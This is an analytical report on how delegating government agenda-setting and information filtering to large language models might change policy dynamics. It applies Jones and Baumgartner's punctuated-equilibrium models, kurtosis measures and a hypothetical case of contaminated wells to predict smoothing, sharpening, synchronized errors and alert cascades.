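# How Delegating Government Attention to AI Could Change Policymaking

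## How governments notice problems, and what AI is being asked to do

Agenda setting is the process by which a government gives some problems serious attention and leaves others alone. Every government hears about far more problems than its officials can look into, through citizens' complaints, agency statistics, reports from scientists and auditors, lobbyists' briefs and news stories. Officials can act only on the problems they notice. Until recently, they relied almost entirely on clerks, advisers and rules of procedure to sift this information. Governments now hand part of that work to artificial intelligence, chiefly large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and can read, classify, summarize and write it.

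The best-developed account of how governments sift information is information-processing theory, which the political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner have developed since the early 1990s. In this theory, policy change depends on how institutions detect, weigh and act on information, as well as on the interests and voting rules that political scientists more often study. The theory grew out of an attempt to explain why policies stay stable for years and then change abruptly. *Information Processing and Policy Dynamics* (Workman, Jones and Jochim, 2009) treats that pattern as one case of a broader phenomenon. The theory was developed to describe people and institutions, well before LLMs existed, so any prediction about AI drawn from it is an inference.

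### Why attention runs short

The theory rests on bounded rationality, a concept from Herbert Simon, who worked on public administration, economics and early AI. In Simon's account, people reason about how to reach their goals, but they have little time, a small working memory and no way to compare every option, so they look for an answer that is good enough. In *Motivational and Emotional Controls*, Simon (1967) wrote that a person can attend to "only a few chunks" at once. Jones and Baumgartner (2005) argue in *The Politics of Attention* that this is the most important limit in politics, because people who take problems one by one are bad at comparing them. They point out that more Americans died on the roads in the month after September 11, 2001 than in the attacks, yet moving money from homeland security to traffic safety would still horrify most people.

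In 1971 Simon turned this fact about minds into a problem of organization. He argued that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention" because information uses up attention. Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) reprints the passage, along with Simon's point that the recipient of a message bears most of its cost. Caulfield (2018), in *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971*, relates Simon's example of a foreign office that overlooked this problem. Its teleprinters fell behind during busy periods in world affairs, so it bought much faster ones, apparently without considering whether the minister and staff could read any faster.

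Government is an extreme case of information oversupply, which is the starting point of *A Model of Choice for Public Policy* (Jones and Baumgartner 2005). Although experts charge for policy information, interest groups have a reason to volunteer it, since officials might otherwise hear only from their rivals. The US Congress has also set up whole agencies whose main product is reports. With so much information, the hard part is deciding what to discard, so an AI tool that finds officials more material addresses a shortage that most of them do not have.

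### Many issues below, a few at the top

A government gets around the limits of its individual members by dividing the work. A transport ministry, a fisheries inspectorate and a tax office each handle their own business at the same time, which the literature calls parallel processing. As a result, according to Cairney (2011) in *Punctuated Equilibrium*, small circles of officials and specialist groups usually settle most policy, largely out of public sight, and it changes little from year to year. Cabinet members, by contrast, can take up only one or a few issues at a time (serial processing), and Cairney says they ignore ninety-nine others for each one they take up. The set of problems a government is actively considering is its agenda.

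Large changes usually need those few people at the top, who are usually busy. In Jones and Baumgartner's example, the public health system runs down while leaders argue about the fairness of taxes. By the time they turn to public health, it needs a big repair, and trouble has begun to build up in the management of public lands. This growing gap between policy and conditions is called error accumulation.

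A signal is any piece of information about a problem that could reach an official. Most signals are uncertain, because the information may be wrong, and ambiguous, because people who accept it may still disagree about what it means. A filter is whatever determines which signals reach an official and in what form, such as a secretary, a rule about which complaints count, or a piece of software. Human filters miss a lot; for years, the American officials and industries that ran pesticide policy treated environmental harm as irrelevant. An AI filter should be compared with that kind of record, since no ministry has ever read everything.

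Friction is the mental and institutional resistance that a signal must overcome before policy changes. Officials who fought for a program, for example, are reluctant to admit that it has failed. Procedures such as vetoes and supermajority requirements add to the friction. In the United States, at least, it is very hard to pass a law, even though it is fairly easy to get a hearing. AI filters act mostly at the hearing stage. They can help officials get through their mail faster, but they do not change the number of votes a bill needs.

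Limited attention and friction together make governments respond too little to most signals and too much to a few, which Jones and Baumgartner call disproportionate information processing. This produces punctuations, which are large, abrupt policy changes after periods of little change. Because nobody can predict when a punctuation will come, researchers check whether policy changes across many programs and years include more tiny changes and more huge ones than a normal distribution (a bell curve) would.

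The usual measure is kurtosis. To calculate it, researchers subtract the average change from each budget line's yearly change, divide by the standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average), raise the result to the fourth power, and average over all the lines. The fourth power gives rare, large changes much more weight. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. If 98 out of 100 budget lines do not move, one rises by 10 percent and one falls by 10 percent, the kurtosis is 50. It would still be 50 if those two lines had moved by 40 percent, because the standard deviation would also be four times as large. Kurtosis therefore measures how unevenly change is spread, not how much change there is.

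A single extreme value can change kurtosis substantially, so some studies use L-kurtosis, which is calculated from the values in rank order and is less sensitive to outliers. A normal distribution has an L-kurtosis of about 0.12. *Why We Should Use the Gini Coefficient to Assess Punctuated Equilibrium Theory* argues for replacing both with the Gini coefficient, the familiar measure of income inequality, but most of the evidence uses kurtosis or L-kurtosis.

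### Four jobs for AI, and sixty letters about wells

"Using AI" in a ministry can mean at least four jobs: sorting messages and routing them to units, summarizing them, ranking them or raising alerts, and drafting options for a decision. These jobs can go wrong in different ways, as a hypothetical case shows.

Over three months, an environment ministry receives 40,000 messages. Sixty come from one valley, where solvent from a disused airfield is seeping into private wells. Hardly any contain the word "contamination". Residents write that their water smells odd. A vet reports sick calves, a county laboratory sends a spreadsheet with one reading over the legal limit, and a retired well driller writes a rambling letter explaining why the airfield is probably the source.

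Suppose the sorting software sends 25 of these to the drinking-water unit, 15 to agriculture because of the animals, 12 to the desk for waste and odors, and 8 to general correspondence. Each choice is defensible, but the ministry's division of labor has split one problem into four, and no unit has enough complaints to worry about. An LLM could instead connect complaints about calves with complaints about kitchen taps, even when their wording differs so much that a mailroom clerk would have filed them separately. It could also connect too much, including city complaints about the taste of chlorine until a local leak looks like a national crisis.

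In the drinking-water unit, the 25 messages arrive with 900 others, and the head of the unit reads a one-page summary. The line "Residents raised concerns about water quality and charges" would be accurate, but it would not mention the valley. The driller's letter is the most useful message and perhaps the most likely to be left out, because only one person raised its point. A 2026 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute gives a general reason to expect this. Every summary discards something, and developers who train a statistical model to do well on average accept worse results on rare cases, and the model sometimes gives no warning when it encounters one. The essay cites the political scientist Daniel Berliner, who argues that language software is good at finding broad clusters in public comments but bad at finding novel remarks. This argument is about how such models work in general,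 and it doesn't establish how often a current LLM told to look for oddities would miss the driller's letter. A summary can also overstate a signal, because if it dropped the driller's "probably", the head of the unit would read a suspected culprit as a proven one.

Ranking comes closest to setting the agenda, because busy people stop reading partway down a list. Somebody has to decide how much weight to give the number of reports, their severity and the reliability of the sender. Jones and Baumgartner call this the index construction problem, and officials faced it long before they had software. An alert that requires 50 reports on one topic in a month will miss 25 reports spread over three months. If laboratory readings get a heavy weight, the one spreadsheet could move the valley to first place. Jones and Baumgartner also note that a signal strong enough to bring action in a quiet period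 may bring none when the agenda is crowded, so in a month of floods the wells may just miss a top-ten list. If a newspaper then runs the story and 3,000 near-identical emails arrive, the wells jump to the top, although the water is no worse than it was in the spring.

By the time anyone asks for options, the valley has the minister's attention, and how the draft defines the problem matters most. An LLM asked what to do about bad well water might propose bottled water, household filters and a testing program. Those measures deal with the wells but not the airfield, and if the driller's letter was dropped two steps earlier, nothing in the file would prompt a different answer. People also define problems too narrowly without AI. In the 1950s, American policymakers saw nuclear power as progress and gave its dangers almost no weight; a decade later, policymakers were also considering environmental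 harm, workplace safety and the spread of weapons. A draft can also go too far in the other direction, for instance if the model relies too heavily on a notorious poisoning case and recommends closing every private well in the region.

Later steps rarely recover what an earlier step loses. Caulfield reports that Karl Deutsch, a political scientist who responded to Simon in 1971, thought organizations should accept some redundancy for this reason, with overlapping channels so that no single bottleneck can eliminate a signal. One such channel would be a field inspector who can telephone the minister's office. Adding a second copy of the same LLM would help little, since it would tend to miss the same letters.

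### Simon's test

Simon also proposed a test for such tools. A new information processor, whether a computer or a new office, reduces the load on the rest of the organization only if it takes in more of the information others used to receive than it passes on, or in Simon's words, "if it listens and thinks more than it speaks". *Information and Attention*, a commentary on the 1971 paper, quotes the corollary that the crucial design question is how much information the system will keep from everyone else.

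The ministry could apply the test by measuring staff time. If staff read all 40,000 messages at two minutes each, the mail takes them about 103 hours a week. Software that replaces this reading with a weekly one-page summary passes easily. But if the same software also raises 300 alerts a week, and staff spend ten minutes checking each one against the original messages, the checking takes 50 hours. If it also drafts a set of options for every alert, and each set takes fifteen minutes to read, the total rises to 125 hours, which is more than staff spent reading all the mail themselves.

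Passing Simon's test doesn't guarantee that a ministry will notice serious problems, though. The test measures how much a system reduces the demands on officials' attention, so software that deleted the whole inbox would pass. A ministry could meet the test every week while people in the valley kept drinking water contaminated with solvent.

Giving this work to AI raises three questions. First, does the agenda change, so that problems like the valley's reach ministers sooner than they would have through clerks and advisers, or later, or never? Second, does policy change become more punctuated, with longer quiet periods and larger sudden shifts, or less so because small corrections arrive in time? Third, who sets priorities when a weight in a ranking formula can determine what a minister hears about, and the minister may not know that anyone chose that weight?

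## The mathematical model linking attention to policy change

Whether AI filters would make policy change more or less punctuated depends on what causes punctuations. Jones and Baumgartner's 2005 article, *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*, puts their theory of those causes into equations. About half of the article deals with how officials combine information, and the rest with how hard it is for an institution to act.

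### Incrementalism as a random walk

The starting point is incrementalism, the theory that Jones and Baumgartner wanted to replace. It had dominated thinking about policy change since the late 1950s. Incrementalists held that officials take last year's policy as given and adjust it a little:

P(t) = P(t−1) + e(t)

Here P(t) is this year's policy, such as a program's budget, P(t−1) is last year's, and e(t) is the adjustment. Incrementalists could explain why officials stay close to the status quo, but not how they choose a particular adjustment, so they modeled the adjustment as random. That makes policy a random walk, a series in which each step starts where the last one ended and can't be predicted from earlier steps.

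The adjustment is the sum of many influences, such as rising wage costs, falling demand for a service, complaints from a lobby, or the arrival of a new minister. By the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent influences roughly follows a normal distribution, even if the individual influences do not, as long as none of them dominates. Extreme totals are rare because most of the influences would have to push hard in the same direction in the same year, and usually they partly cancel. So if incrementalism is right, yearly changes collected from many programs should form a bell curve.

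This prediction let researchers avoid an old argument about how large a change had to be before it stopped counting as incremental. Individual changes could not settle that argument, but researchers could test whether the whole distribution of changes was normal, which requires no cutoff.

Budgets also grow with the economy, but this growth does not change the prediction much. If every program's budget increases in proportion to its size, the yearly percentage change is a constant plus a random part. The constant, about 4 percent for the typical American program since 1947, shifts the center of the bell curve without changing its shape.

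### The implicit index

To explain where the adjustment comes from, Jones and Baumgartner imagine an official who has plenty of information, none of it fully reliable. The best such an official can do is to give each indicator a weight, according to how relevant and reliable it is, and add them up:

L = w₁I₁ + w₂I₂ + … + wₖIₖ + g

Each I is an indicator, each w is its weight, and g is random error. The official then changes policy in proportion to L. Jones and Baumgartner call L an implicit index because hardly anyone writes it down. They borrow an example from the political scientist Douglas Arnold, who described how legislators guess what voters might come to care about. The legislators read their mail, talk to constituents, watch how issues develop and learn from colleagues' mistakes, then somehow combine all this into one estimate. For the valley with the contaminated wells, the indicators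 might be complaints, sick animals, laboratory readings and press reports.

If the weights are fairly even, the central limit theorem applies again, and both the index and the policy changes that follow it are roughly normally distributed. An official who responds in proportion to a balanced index therefore produces the same kind of distribution as an incrementalist. Jones and Baumgartner conclude that incrementalism implicitly assumed that officials process information proportionately.

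They tested this with a simulation. They drew 10,000 random numbers for each of five indicators and distorted each series with a different formula (third, fifth and seventh powers, a logarithm and an exponential). They made all five non-normal because indicators of wars or financial crises would not be normal either. When they added the five with equal weights, the index had a kurtosis of 2.94, very close to the normal distribution's 3. When they instead gave the cubed indicator a weight of 0.8 and the other four 0.05 each, the kurtosis rose to 5.65.

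Jones and Baumgartner call the real-world version of the second case "indicator lock". An example in their book is the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. Before American television showed the photographs in spring 2004, a Red Cross study, reports from soldiers and letters to members of Congress from military policemen's relatives had all pointed to trouble. In terms of the index, those earlier indicators had weights near zero. Once the photographs appeared, the photographs had nearly all the weight, and Congress discussed little else for days.

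### What the weights let through

The two simulations cover only two sets of weights, but a short formula covers the rest. Take excess kurtosis, which is kurtosis minus 3, so that a normal distribution scores zero. Suppose the indicators are independent and all have the same variance and the same excess kurtosis. The share of that excess kurtosis that survives in the index is then

(w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ + … + wₖ⁴) ÷ (w₁² + w₂² + … + wₖ²)²

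The formula contains fourth powers because kurtosis is an average of fourth powers, and squares because kurtosis is measured relative to the variance. With five equal weights of 0.2, the numerator is 0.008 and the denominator is 0.04, so the index keeps 20 percent of the indicators' excess kurtosis, the amount above the normal distribution's value of 3. With one weight of 0.8 and four of 0.05, the numerator is about 0.410 and the denominator about 0.423, so the index keeps about 97 percent. If each indicator had a kurtosis of 13, the equally weighted index would have a kurtosis of 5 and the unequally weighted one about 12.7.

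Milder imbalances matter too. With one weight of 0.4 and four of 0.15, which many officials would consider a sensible emphasis, 44 percent survives. Twenty equally weighted indicators would bring the share down to 5 percent, but only if they are independent. If a ministry tracks complaints, phone calls, petitions and parliamentary questions, and all four jump whenever one newspaper runs a story, it has close to a single indicator.

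By the formula, weights cannot create extreme values by themselves. They determine how much of the indicators' own extremeness reaches the index, and if every independent indicator were normal, the index would be normal under any weights. Jones and Baumgartner are therefore wrong to write that the second distribution's shape "can only have been generated by the weights". They partly concede this when they remark that an official who relied on one normally distributed indicator would just be getting lucky.

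*Are Political Systems Poised between the "Order" of Friction and the "Chaos" of Urgency?* (Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2006) describes a case in which that luck is plausible. Quarterly changes in American economic output from 1947 to 2005 follow a normal distribution. A government that tied its budget to economic output alone would therefore produce normally distributed budget changes while ignoring every other problem. So a normal distribution of policy changes is weaker evidence of balanced attention than the 2005 article suggests.

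The figure of 5.65 is unexpectedly high. The dominant indicator in that simulation was the cube of a uniform random number (one for which every value in a range is equally likely), and elsewhere in the same article such a cube has a kurtosis of only 3.70. An index made up almost entirely of that indicator should have about the same kurtosis. The set-up must differ from the published description, so the simulation is better evidence that lopsided weights raise kurtosis than of how much they raise it.

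Policy can also show too many extreme changes without any mistake by officials. *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions* (Jones, Sulkin and Larsen, 2003) lists three ways the central limit theorem can fail: the indicators may not be independent, officials may rely too heavily on one source, or the indicators may take such extreme values that their variance is infinite. Only the second is about how officials process information. A pandemic that pushes up hospital admissions, unemployment and public debt in the same month would produce a jump even in a perfectly balanced index. Giving one source a heavy weight isn't always an error either. If one laboratory reading is far more reliable than sixty letters, it should count for more, but the formula doesn't distinguish a justified weight of 0.8 from the same weight chosen in panic.

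### Four kinds of cost

So far, the model covers what officials notice and how they combine it. Friction arises when they act on it. Jones and colleagues had divided the costs of responding to a changing world into four kinds, and the 2005 article uses the same list.

| Cost | When it arises | In the valley |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Nobody knows there is a decision to make | The sixty letters sit in four different units |
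| Information | Officials know there is a decision and need to find out more | The ministry pays to test the wells |
| Decision | The people involved have to agree | The ministry, the treasury and the airfield's owner argue over the bill |
| Transaction | They have agreed and must carry out the agreement | Inspectors check that the contractor removed the solvent |

Jones and Baumgartner combine decision and transaction costs because, in a democracy, reaching agreement usually takes far more effort than the paperwork afterwards. Information and cognitive costs occur in every organization, whereas decision costs depend heavily on the organization's rules.

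Cognitive costs are the easiest to overlook because nobody decides to incur them. An official can judge whether testing a valley's wells is worth the money only after somebody has noticed the valley. AI filters would mainly affect cognitive and information costs, so their effect on policy depends partly on how large the other costs are.

### The response rule

An institution with no costs at all would respond to each signal in proportion:

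R = bS

S is the strength of the signal, R is the change in policy, and b says how much response each unit of signal brings. Jones and Baumgartner's nearest real example is the textbook competitive market. If every response also has a fixed cost C, the rule becomes

R = bS − C

and the institution does nothing until the signal is strong enough to cover the cost. With b at 1 and C at 2, a signal of 1 brings no response, a signal of 3 brings a response of 1, and a signal of 10 brings a response of 8.

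A fixed cost is enough to make policy look punctuated. Jones and Baumgartner say it makes no great difference because it subtracts the same amount each time, but it doesn't do so for signals too weak to get any response. Suppose the signals are normally distributed, with positive ones calling for more of a policy and negative ones for less, and the cost, C, is one standard deviation in either direction. About two-thirds of the signals then produce no response, and the kurtosis of the responses is about 12.

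Their other objection to fixed costs is more persuasive. In politics, costs arise largely because somebody takes the trouble to block a change. Opponents may let a trivial one pass and mobilize against a major one. But a strong signal can also start a bandwagon, and then people who would normally have resisted push for more than the signal warrants. The cost therefore depends on the signal, and Jones and Baumgartner multiply the two instead of subtracting:

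R = bS × C

In this version, C works more like a multiplier that is small for weak signals and large for strong ones. The argument for this is a little inconsistent, because if opponents don't bother to fight trivial changes, weak signals should meet less resistance, not more. The theory of attention gives a better reason to expect little response to weak signals, which is that busy officials never get to them.

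Since nobody knows the exact shape of the curve, the article uses a cubic function, R = bS³, as a stand-in. With b = 1, a signal of one half produces a response of one eighth, and a signal of 2 produces a response of 8. Jones and Baumgartner cubed the signals once to represent cognitive costs and again to represent institutional costs. With normally distributed signals, the kurtosis rose from 3 to 36 after the first cubing and to 977 after the second. With uniformly distributed signals, it rose from 1.8 to 3.7 and then to 9.7.

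The largest of these numbers are not very informative. One variant raised the signals to the seventh power before cubing them and produced a kurtosis of 9,999.96 from 10,000 draws. That is almost the maximum possible for a sample of that size, so a single draw accounted for nearly all of it. The ordering is still reliable, in that two layers of costs make the output more extreme than one layer does.

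Using a cube also means assuming that people ignore a problem for a while and then overreact. Jones and Baumgartner acknowledge that officials can instead react strongly at once and then lose interest as the signal grows. When they used a square root for cognitive costs instead of a cube, the kurtosis fell to 2.5, below that of a normal distribution. They think delay is more common, and they are surer of this for institutional costs, because the American constitution was designed to slow things down. For cognitive costs, evidence about how officials behave is needed to establish which pattern is more common.

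### Error accumulation

In the rules above, each signal is temporary, and one too weak to get a response disappears. Real problems often persist and get worse, so the rules leave out error accumulation. In terms of the index, the "error" is how far actual policy falls short of what a full reading of the indicators would call for, and it carries over from one year to the next.

Jones and colleagues illustrate this with American Social Security, the federal pension program. In 1940 it covered only 6 percent of the elderly. Presidents Roosevelt and Truman both asked for reform, advisory commissions recommended it, and members of Congress introduced 54 bills in 1941 alone. Yet between 1939 and 1950, Congress made only two very minor adjustments. Then, in August 1950, Truman signed a law that raised benefits by 77 percent and greatly expanded the number of people covered. Inflation-adjusted spending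 rose by 25 percent in one fiscal year and 37 percent in the next. Decision costs had held reform back more than a lack of attention did, since plenty of people in Washington had noticed the problem.

A simplified case shows what waiting does to the statistics. It is an illustration and not an estimate for any real program. Suppose a problem grows by exactly one unit a year. Policy does not move until the gap reaches C units, and then it closes the whole gap at once. If C is 10, the yearly policy changes are nine zeros followed by a 10, over and over. The share of years with a change, p, is 1/C, and for a series with only two values like this one,

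kurtosis = 1 ÷ (p(1 − p)) − 3

When the threshold C is 5, p is 0.2 and the kurtosis is 3.25. The kurtosis rises to about 8.1 when C is 10 (p = 0.1) and about 18 when C is 20 (p = 0.05). The input is steady in all three cases, so the jumps come entirely from waiting for it to add up to the threshold.

Over the long run, policy also changes by an average of one unit a year at every threshold. But the threshold affects how far policy lags behind. Measured at the end of each year, after any correction, the gap averages 4.5 units when C is 10 and 2 units when C is 5. That difference matters much more than the kurtosis to people who drink from the wells.

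The policy with a threshold of 5 has a kurtosis of 3.25, close to the normal distribution's 3, but its changes are not normally distributed. Each year it changes by either 0 or 5, never by the moderate amounts that are common in a bell curve. Lowering the threshold to 2 would reduce the kurtosis to 1, well below normal, although policy would still stay the same every other year. If policy moved by one unit every year, in step with the problem, the changes would all be identical and kurtosis would be undefined. A kurtosis near 3 therefore does not prove that a government is responding proportionately, and researchers also need to look at the histogram.

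### Adding noise and leakage

The threshold case is unrealistically neat. Jones and Baumgartner wanted a version with random signals and partial responses. The political scientist James Stimson wrote a program for it, which they ran for a million periods at a time. In each period, the program draws a signal from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If the signal plus the backlog from earlier periods exceeds a threshold, C, policy responds in full. Otherwise, policy responds to only a fraction of the signal, λ (lambda), and the rest joins the backlog.

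With λ at 0.4, for example, a signal of 1 that falls below the threshold gets a response of 0.4, and the other 0.6 carries over. If the next signal points the other way, it cancels some of this backlog. This represents problems that go away on their own, which the simple threshold case leaves out. For example, a program that officials neglected for three years may turn out not to have needed the money.

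When λ is 1, everything gets through, and the kurtosis of the responses is 3 whatever the threshold. Kurtosis rises as λ falls or C rises. With a high threshold and very little leakage, almost nothing happens in most periods and a few changes are very large. Partial responses therefore keep policy smoother even where the threshold for full action is high. In a ministry, leakage might mean that an inspector can order bottled water for a valley without waiting for a new law.

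For one run, with C at 3 and λ at 0.4, the article reports a kurtosis of about 371. The published equation would limit the kurtosis to roughly 117, because each response is either the whole current signal or 40 percent of it. The program must have done something that the equation omits, so here too the ordering of the kurtosis values is more trustworthy than their sizes. Baumgartner (2009) compared real institutions and found a similar pattern. In each country studied, institutions with higher decision costs had higher kurtosis.

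### Why friction is not enough

The 2005 article noted that the simulated changes did not match American budgets exactly. The real data had a taller peak and more very large changes. Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues returned to this a year later, using the same simulation along with budget data from seven countries to look at how quickly changes become rarer as they get bigger.

In the simulation, the frequency of changes declined exponentially with their size, so each additional step in size cut the frequency by the same proportion. Suppose changes of 20 percent are half as common as changes of 10 percent. If the frequency halves again with every further 10 points, changes of 100 percent are 512 times rarer than changes of 10 percent. Budgets mostly followed a power function, in which each doubling of size cuts the frequency by the same proportion. If each doubling halves the frequency,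 changes of 100 percent are only ten times rarer than changes of 10 percent. Friction with error accumulation can explain why moderate changes are scarce, but it doesn't produce enough huge ones.

The 2006 paper attributes the rest to urgency that spreads from person to person, although Jones and colleagues say they could not confirm this directly. In their book, Jones and Baumgartner call this a cascade. People respond to one another's reactions as well as to the original problem, so one change sets off a larger one. They draw on simulations of financial markets in which traders imitate each other. The more widely the traders communicate, the more likely a crash becomes, and even a trivial event may set one off. Without communication, crashes happen only in proportion to outside events.

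Cascades also undermine the protection against indicator lock that the implicit index seems to offer. The misjudgments of a hundred officials should mostly cancel if the officials judge separately. But if they all take their cue from the same few colleagues, or from the same ranked list, their judgments are no longer independent, and a mistake at the source reaches all of them at once.

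## What the model predicts when AI does the filtering

An AI filter could make policy changes smaller or larger, depending on which part of Jones and Baumgartner's model it affects. It could change the weights officials give to different indicators, how big a problem must get before anyone notices it, how often several offices make the same mistake, or how strongly officials react to one another. Applying these mechanisms to AI is this report's inference, except where a newer source makes the same argument.

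### Smoothing

The most hopeful prediction is that policy changes become smaller and more frequent. Officials who hear about a problem sooner can correct it while it is small, and software that reads every source helps them avoid relying on just one. As in the 2005 article, errors accumulate until they reach the threshold for action, so with a lower threshold, a steadily growing problem gets smaller corrections more often.

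In the valley with the contaminated wells, an LLM might link the sick calves, the odd smell and the laboratory reading within weeks. An inspector might then order bottled water and more tests, but only with the authority and budget to act without waiting for the minister. Smoothing is therefore most likely in routine work such as inspections, repairs and official guidance, where one office can act alone.

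The inspector also needs a reason to act. Jones and Baumgartner argue that institutions correct errors by giving people incentives to correct them. A legislator who misreads the voters may lose the next election, and an executive who ignores the market may see the company's value fall. An AI filter provides information but doesn't penalize anyone for ignoring it. An inspectorate that gets into trouble only when newspapers report a problem may keep waiting for those reports, however good its AI alerts are.

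Smoothing also requires that sources be reasonably independent and that the volume of incoming messages not grow fast enough to use up the time saved.

Researchers could compare inspectorates that adopt such a tool with similar ones that don't. The prediction is wrong if the adopters respond no faster to the first signs of a problem and their corrections are neither smaller nor more frequent. A fall in kurtosis would not be enough to confirm the prediction, because an office that reacted to every faint alert could also have low kurtosis, as in the square-root version of the model. Researchers could also check how often offices later reverse their corrections, since frequent reversals would suggest false alarms.

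### A moved bottleneck

Even a perfect filter may change little where the main obstacle is getting people to agree. Suppose a problem grows by one unit a year. A ministry notices it when the gap between policy and conditions reaches 5 units, and parliament acts when the gap reaches 10, so policy changes by 10 units every ten years. If AI cuts the ministry's threshold from 5 to 1, the ministry knows about the problem for nine years before parliament acts, instead of five, but policy changes on the same schedule and by the same amount. Better detection speeds up policy only if the ministry's threshold was higher than parliament's. If the ministry's threshold had been 15, the same tool would shorten the wait from fifteen years to ten, and further improvements in detection would have no effect.

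John Padgett's model of budgeting leads to a similar conclusion. *Policy Punctuations*, an undated draft chapter on Baumgartner's university website, describes how officials in this model consider possible budget changes one at a time, starting close to the current budget, until they find one that passes two tests. The change must be justified on its merits, which has probability p, and acceptable in the current fiscal climate, which has probability k, so the chance that officials accept it is p × k. Better information can raise p but does little to raise k. If k is 0.1, raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the chance of acceptance from 5 to 9 percent, and if k is 0, the chance stays at zero regardless of the evidence.

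The long wait for Social Security reform in the 1940s fits this pattern. According to the draft chapter, committees in both houses of Congress held hearings and reported bills. Expansion would even have raised money during the war, because most of the new contributors would not retire for years. But Republicans had counterarguments, and interest rose and fell. There were only 17 bills in 1943, less than a third of the 1941 number. An AI filter might have kept the subject in front of Congress that year, but it could not have produced the votes needed to pass reform.

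The two-threshold example assumes that parliament responds to the size of a problem. If agreement instead takes a fixed amount of time, earlier detection does help. Suppose bargaining always takes five years from the day the ministry notices the problem. A ministry that notices at 5 units gets action in year ten, while one that notices at 1 unit gets it in year six, when the gap is 6 units.

If parliament does respond to size, better detection mainly lengthens the list of known, unsolved problems. Suppose there are 20 problems with evenly spread starting dates. With a detection threshold of 5, the ministry knows of roughly 10 unsolved problems at the end of any year. With a threshold of 1, it knows of roughly 18, but the agenda still has the same few places for them.

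Baumgartner found a link between decision costs and punctuation within each country studied. The claim that AI would leave those costs unchanged is an inference, and it would be wrong if LLMs proved good at drafting compromises that opponents accept. The prediction would fail if legislatures that adopted AI filters began passing smaller, more frequent laws while their voting rules and party balance stayed the same.

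### Sharpening

An AI filter can also make corrections rarer and larger if it drops unusual signals or gives one theme too much weight. Suppose two problems each grow by one unit a year, and officials act on each at 10 units. A new filter then makes one problem look twice as serious as it is and the other half as serious. Officials now correct the overstated problem by 5 units every five years and the understated one by 20 units every twenty years. Policy still changes by the same total amount over twenty years, but the kurtosis of the pooled changes rises from 8.1 to about 25, and the average gap from 4.5 units to 5.75. A ministry that evaluated the filter only on the overstated problem would conclude that the filter had smoothed policy.

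One reason to expect this from LLMs is that they learn from existing text. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) notes that what is absent from a model's training data is largely absent from its output, and that common phrasings are likelier than rare ones. This applies most directly to drafting policy options, where the model has to supply the ideas. The argument is weaker for summaries, because the model reads the well driller's letter even if nothing like it was in the training data.

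Another reason is how a system ranks events. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026), a speculative paper about government after AI has reached human-level general ability, argues that systems designed to hold attention rank sudden, emotional events above slow dangers. Each crisis then pulls analysts out of prevention work, so the slow dangers get even less attention. This argument assumes that the system ranks by engagement, as social media platforms do. A ministry could avoid this kind of sharpening by ranking by severity instead.

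Sahoo also models how an institution loses its capacity to challenge AI recommendations. In the model, that capacity shrinks by 8 percent a year under full delegation and by another 9 percent if nobody uses it. With both losses, half of it is gone in less than four years. The rates come from research on outsourcing, organizational memory and skill loss, so they are weak evidence about ministries. Still, a filter that drops rare signals does more harm when staff no longer know how to look for them.

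To test for sharpening, researchers could sort problems by how common their signals are. It would count against the prediction if problems with few or oddly worded signals were corrected as early after AI adoption as before, and the corrections were no larger. Jones and Baumgartner describe the danger of relying too heavily on one indicator in their published work, and the two-problem example is an inference from it.

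### Synchronizing

When many offices use the same model, they may all miss the same things. Under the old arrangement, four different people read the letters about the wells, one in each unit that received them. If each reader had a 30 percent chance of overlooking the contamination, and they erred independently, the chance that all four would overlook it was less than 1 percent. If four copies of one model had the same error rate and always made the same mistakes, the chance would be 30 percent. Real copies would differ a little because an LLM picks each word partly at random, so, as Fourie and colleagues note, the same input can produce different outputs. But copies with the same training and instructions draw on the same probabilities, so if one is likely to overlook a letter, the others are too.

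Shared mistakes can make policy change across a whole government more uneven, even if the pattern in each policy area stays the same. For example, a government might have 20 areas, each with a threshold of 10, so that each changes by 10 units about once a decade. If the areas are independent and each has a one-in-ten chance of changing in any year, the total change averages 20 units a year, with a standard deviation of about 13 and a kurtosis of about 3.3. If one blind spot instead hides all 20 problems until the same year, the total is 0 for nine years and 200 in the tenth. The average is still 20 units a year, but the standard deviation rises to 60 and the kurtosis to 8.1.

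Researchers often pool the yearly changes from all areas into one distribution, but in this example the pooled data look identical in both cases. Over an average decade, they contain 180 zeros and 20 changes of 10 units. To detect the difference, researchers would have to add up the changes within each year or check whether areas tend to change together. Even a correlation of only 0.1 between the yearly changes in each pair of areas would raise the standard deviation of the total from 13 to about 23.

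Smoother change within each policy area can hide the fact that the areas are changing at the same time. Suppose a shared model cuts every area's threshold from 10 to 5 but also synchronizes the areas. Each area now gets smaller and more frequent corrections, which looks like success. But the government as a whole changes nothing for four years and then changes by 100 units in the fifth, and the standard deviation of its yearly changes is 40 instead of 13. The kurtosis of the total barely changes, so it would not reveal the problem.

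Leaders' limited attention would make the policy areas move less in lockstep. If a cabinet can deal with only two areas a year and all 20 reach their threshold of 10 in year ten, the last two have to wait until year nineteen. By then, each has a gap of 19 units. After that, the areas come due two at a time. The first shared failure would therefore do the most damage, and the jump to 200 might never appear in yearly totals.

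Problems could also surface together if a supplier updates the model and every office discovers its backlog of missed problems in the same month. Either way, the prediction requires that offices share a model or use models that miss similar problems, and that they have no other way to catch what the models miss. *Policy Punctuations* notes that the theory relies on independent inputs, but applying it to shared AI models is an inference. That inference would be wrong if offices using the same model were no more likely to miss the same problems, or to change policy in the same years, than offices using different ones. Researchers testing this would have to account for recessions and other events that affect every office at once.

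### Cascades

AI filters may also react to one another. Suppose each alert prompts an average of r further alerts, because other offices' software treats it as news. One original alert leads to r more, those lead to r², and so on, and the total is

1 + r + r² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − r)

as long as r is below 1. When r is 0.5, the total is 2 alerts. Raising r to 0.9 lifts it to 10, and raising it again to 0.95 lifts it to 20. At 1 or above, the expected total has no limit, and the burst stops only when people run out of time or interest.

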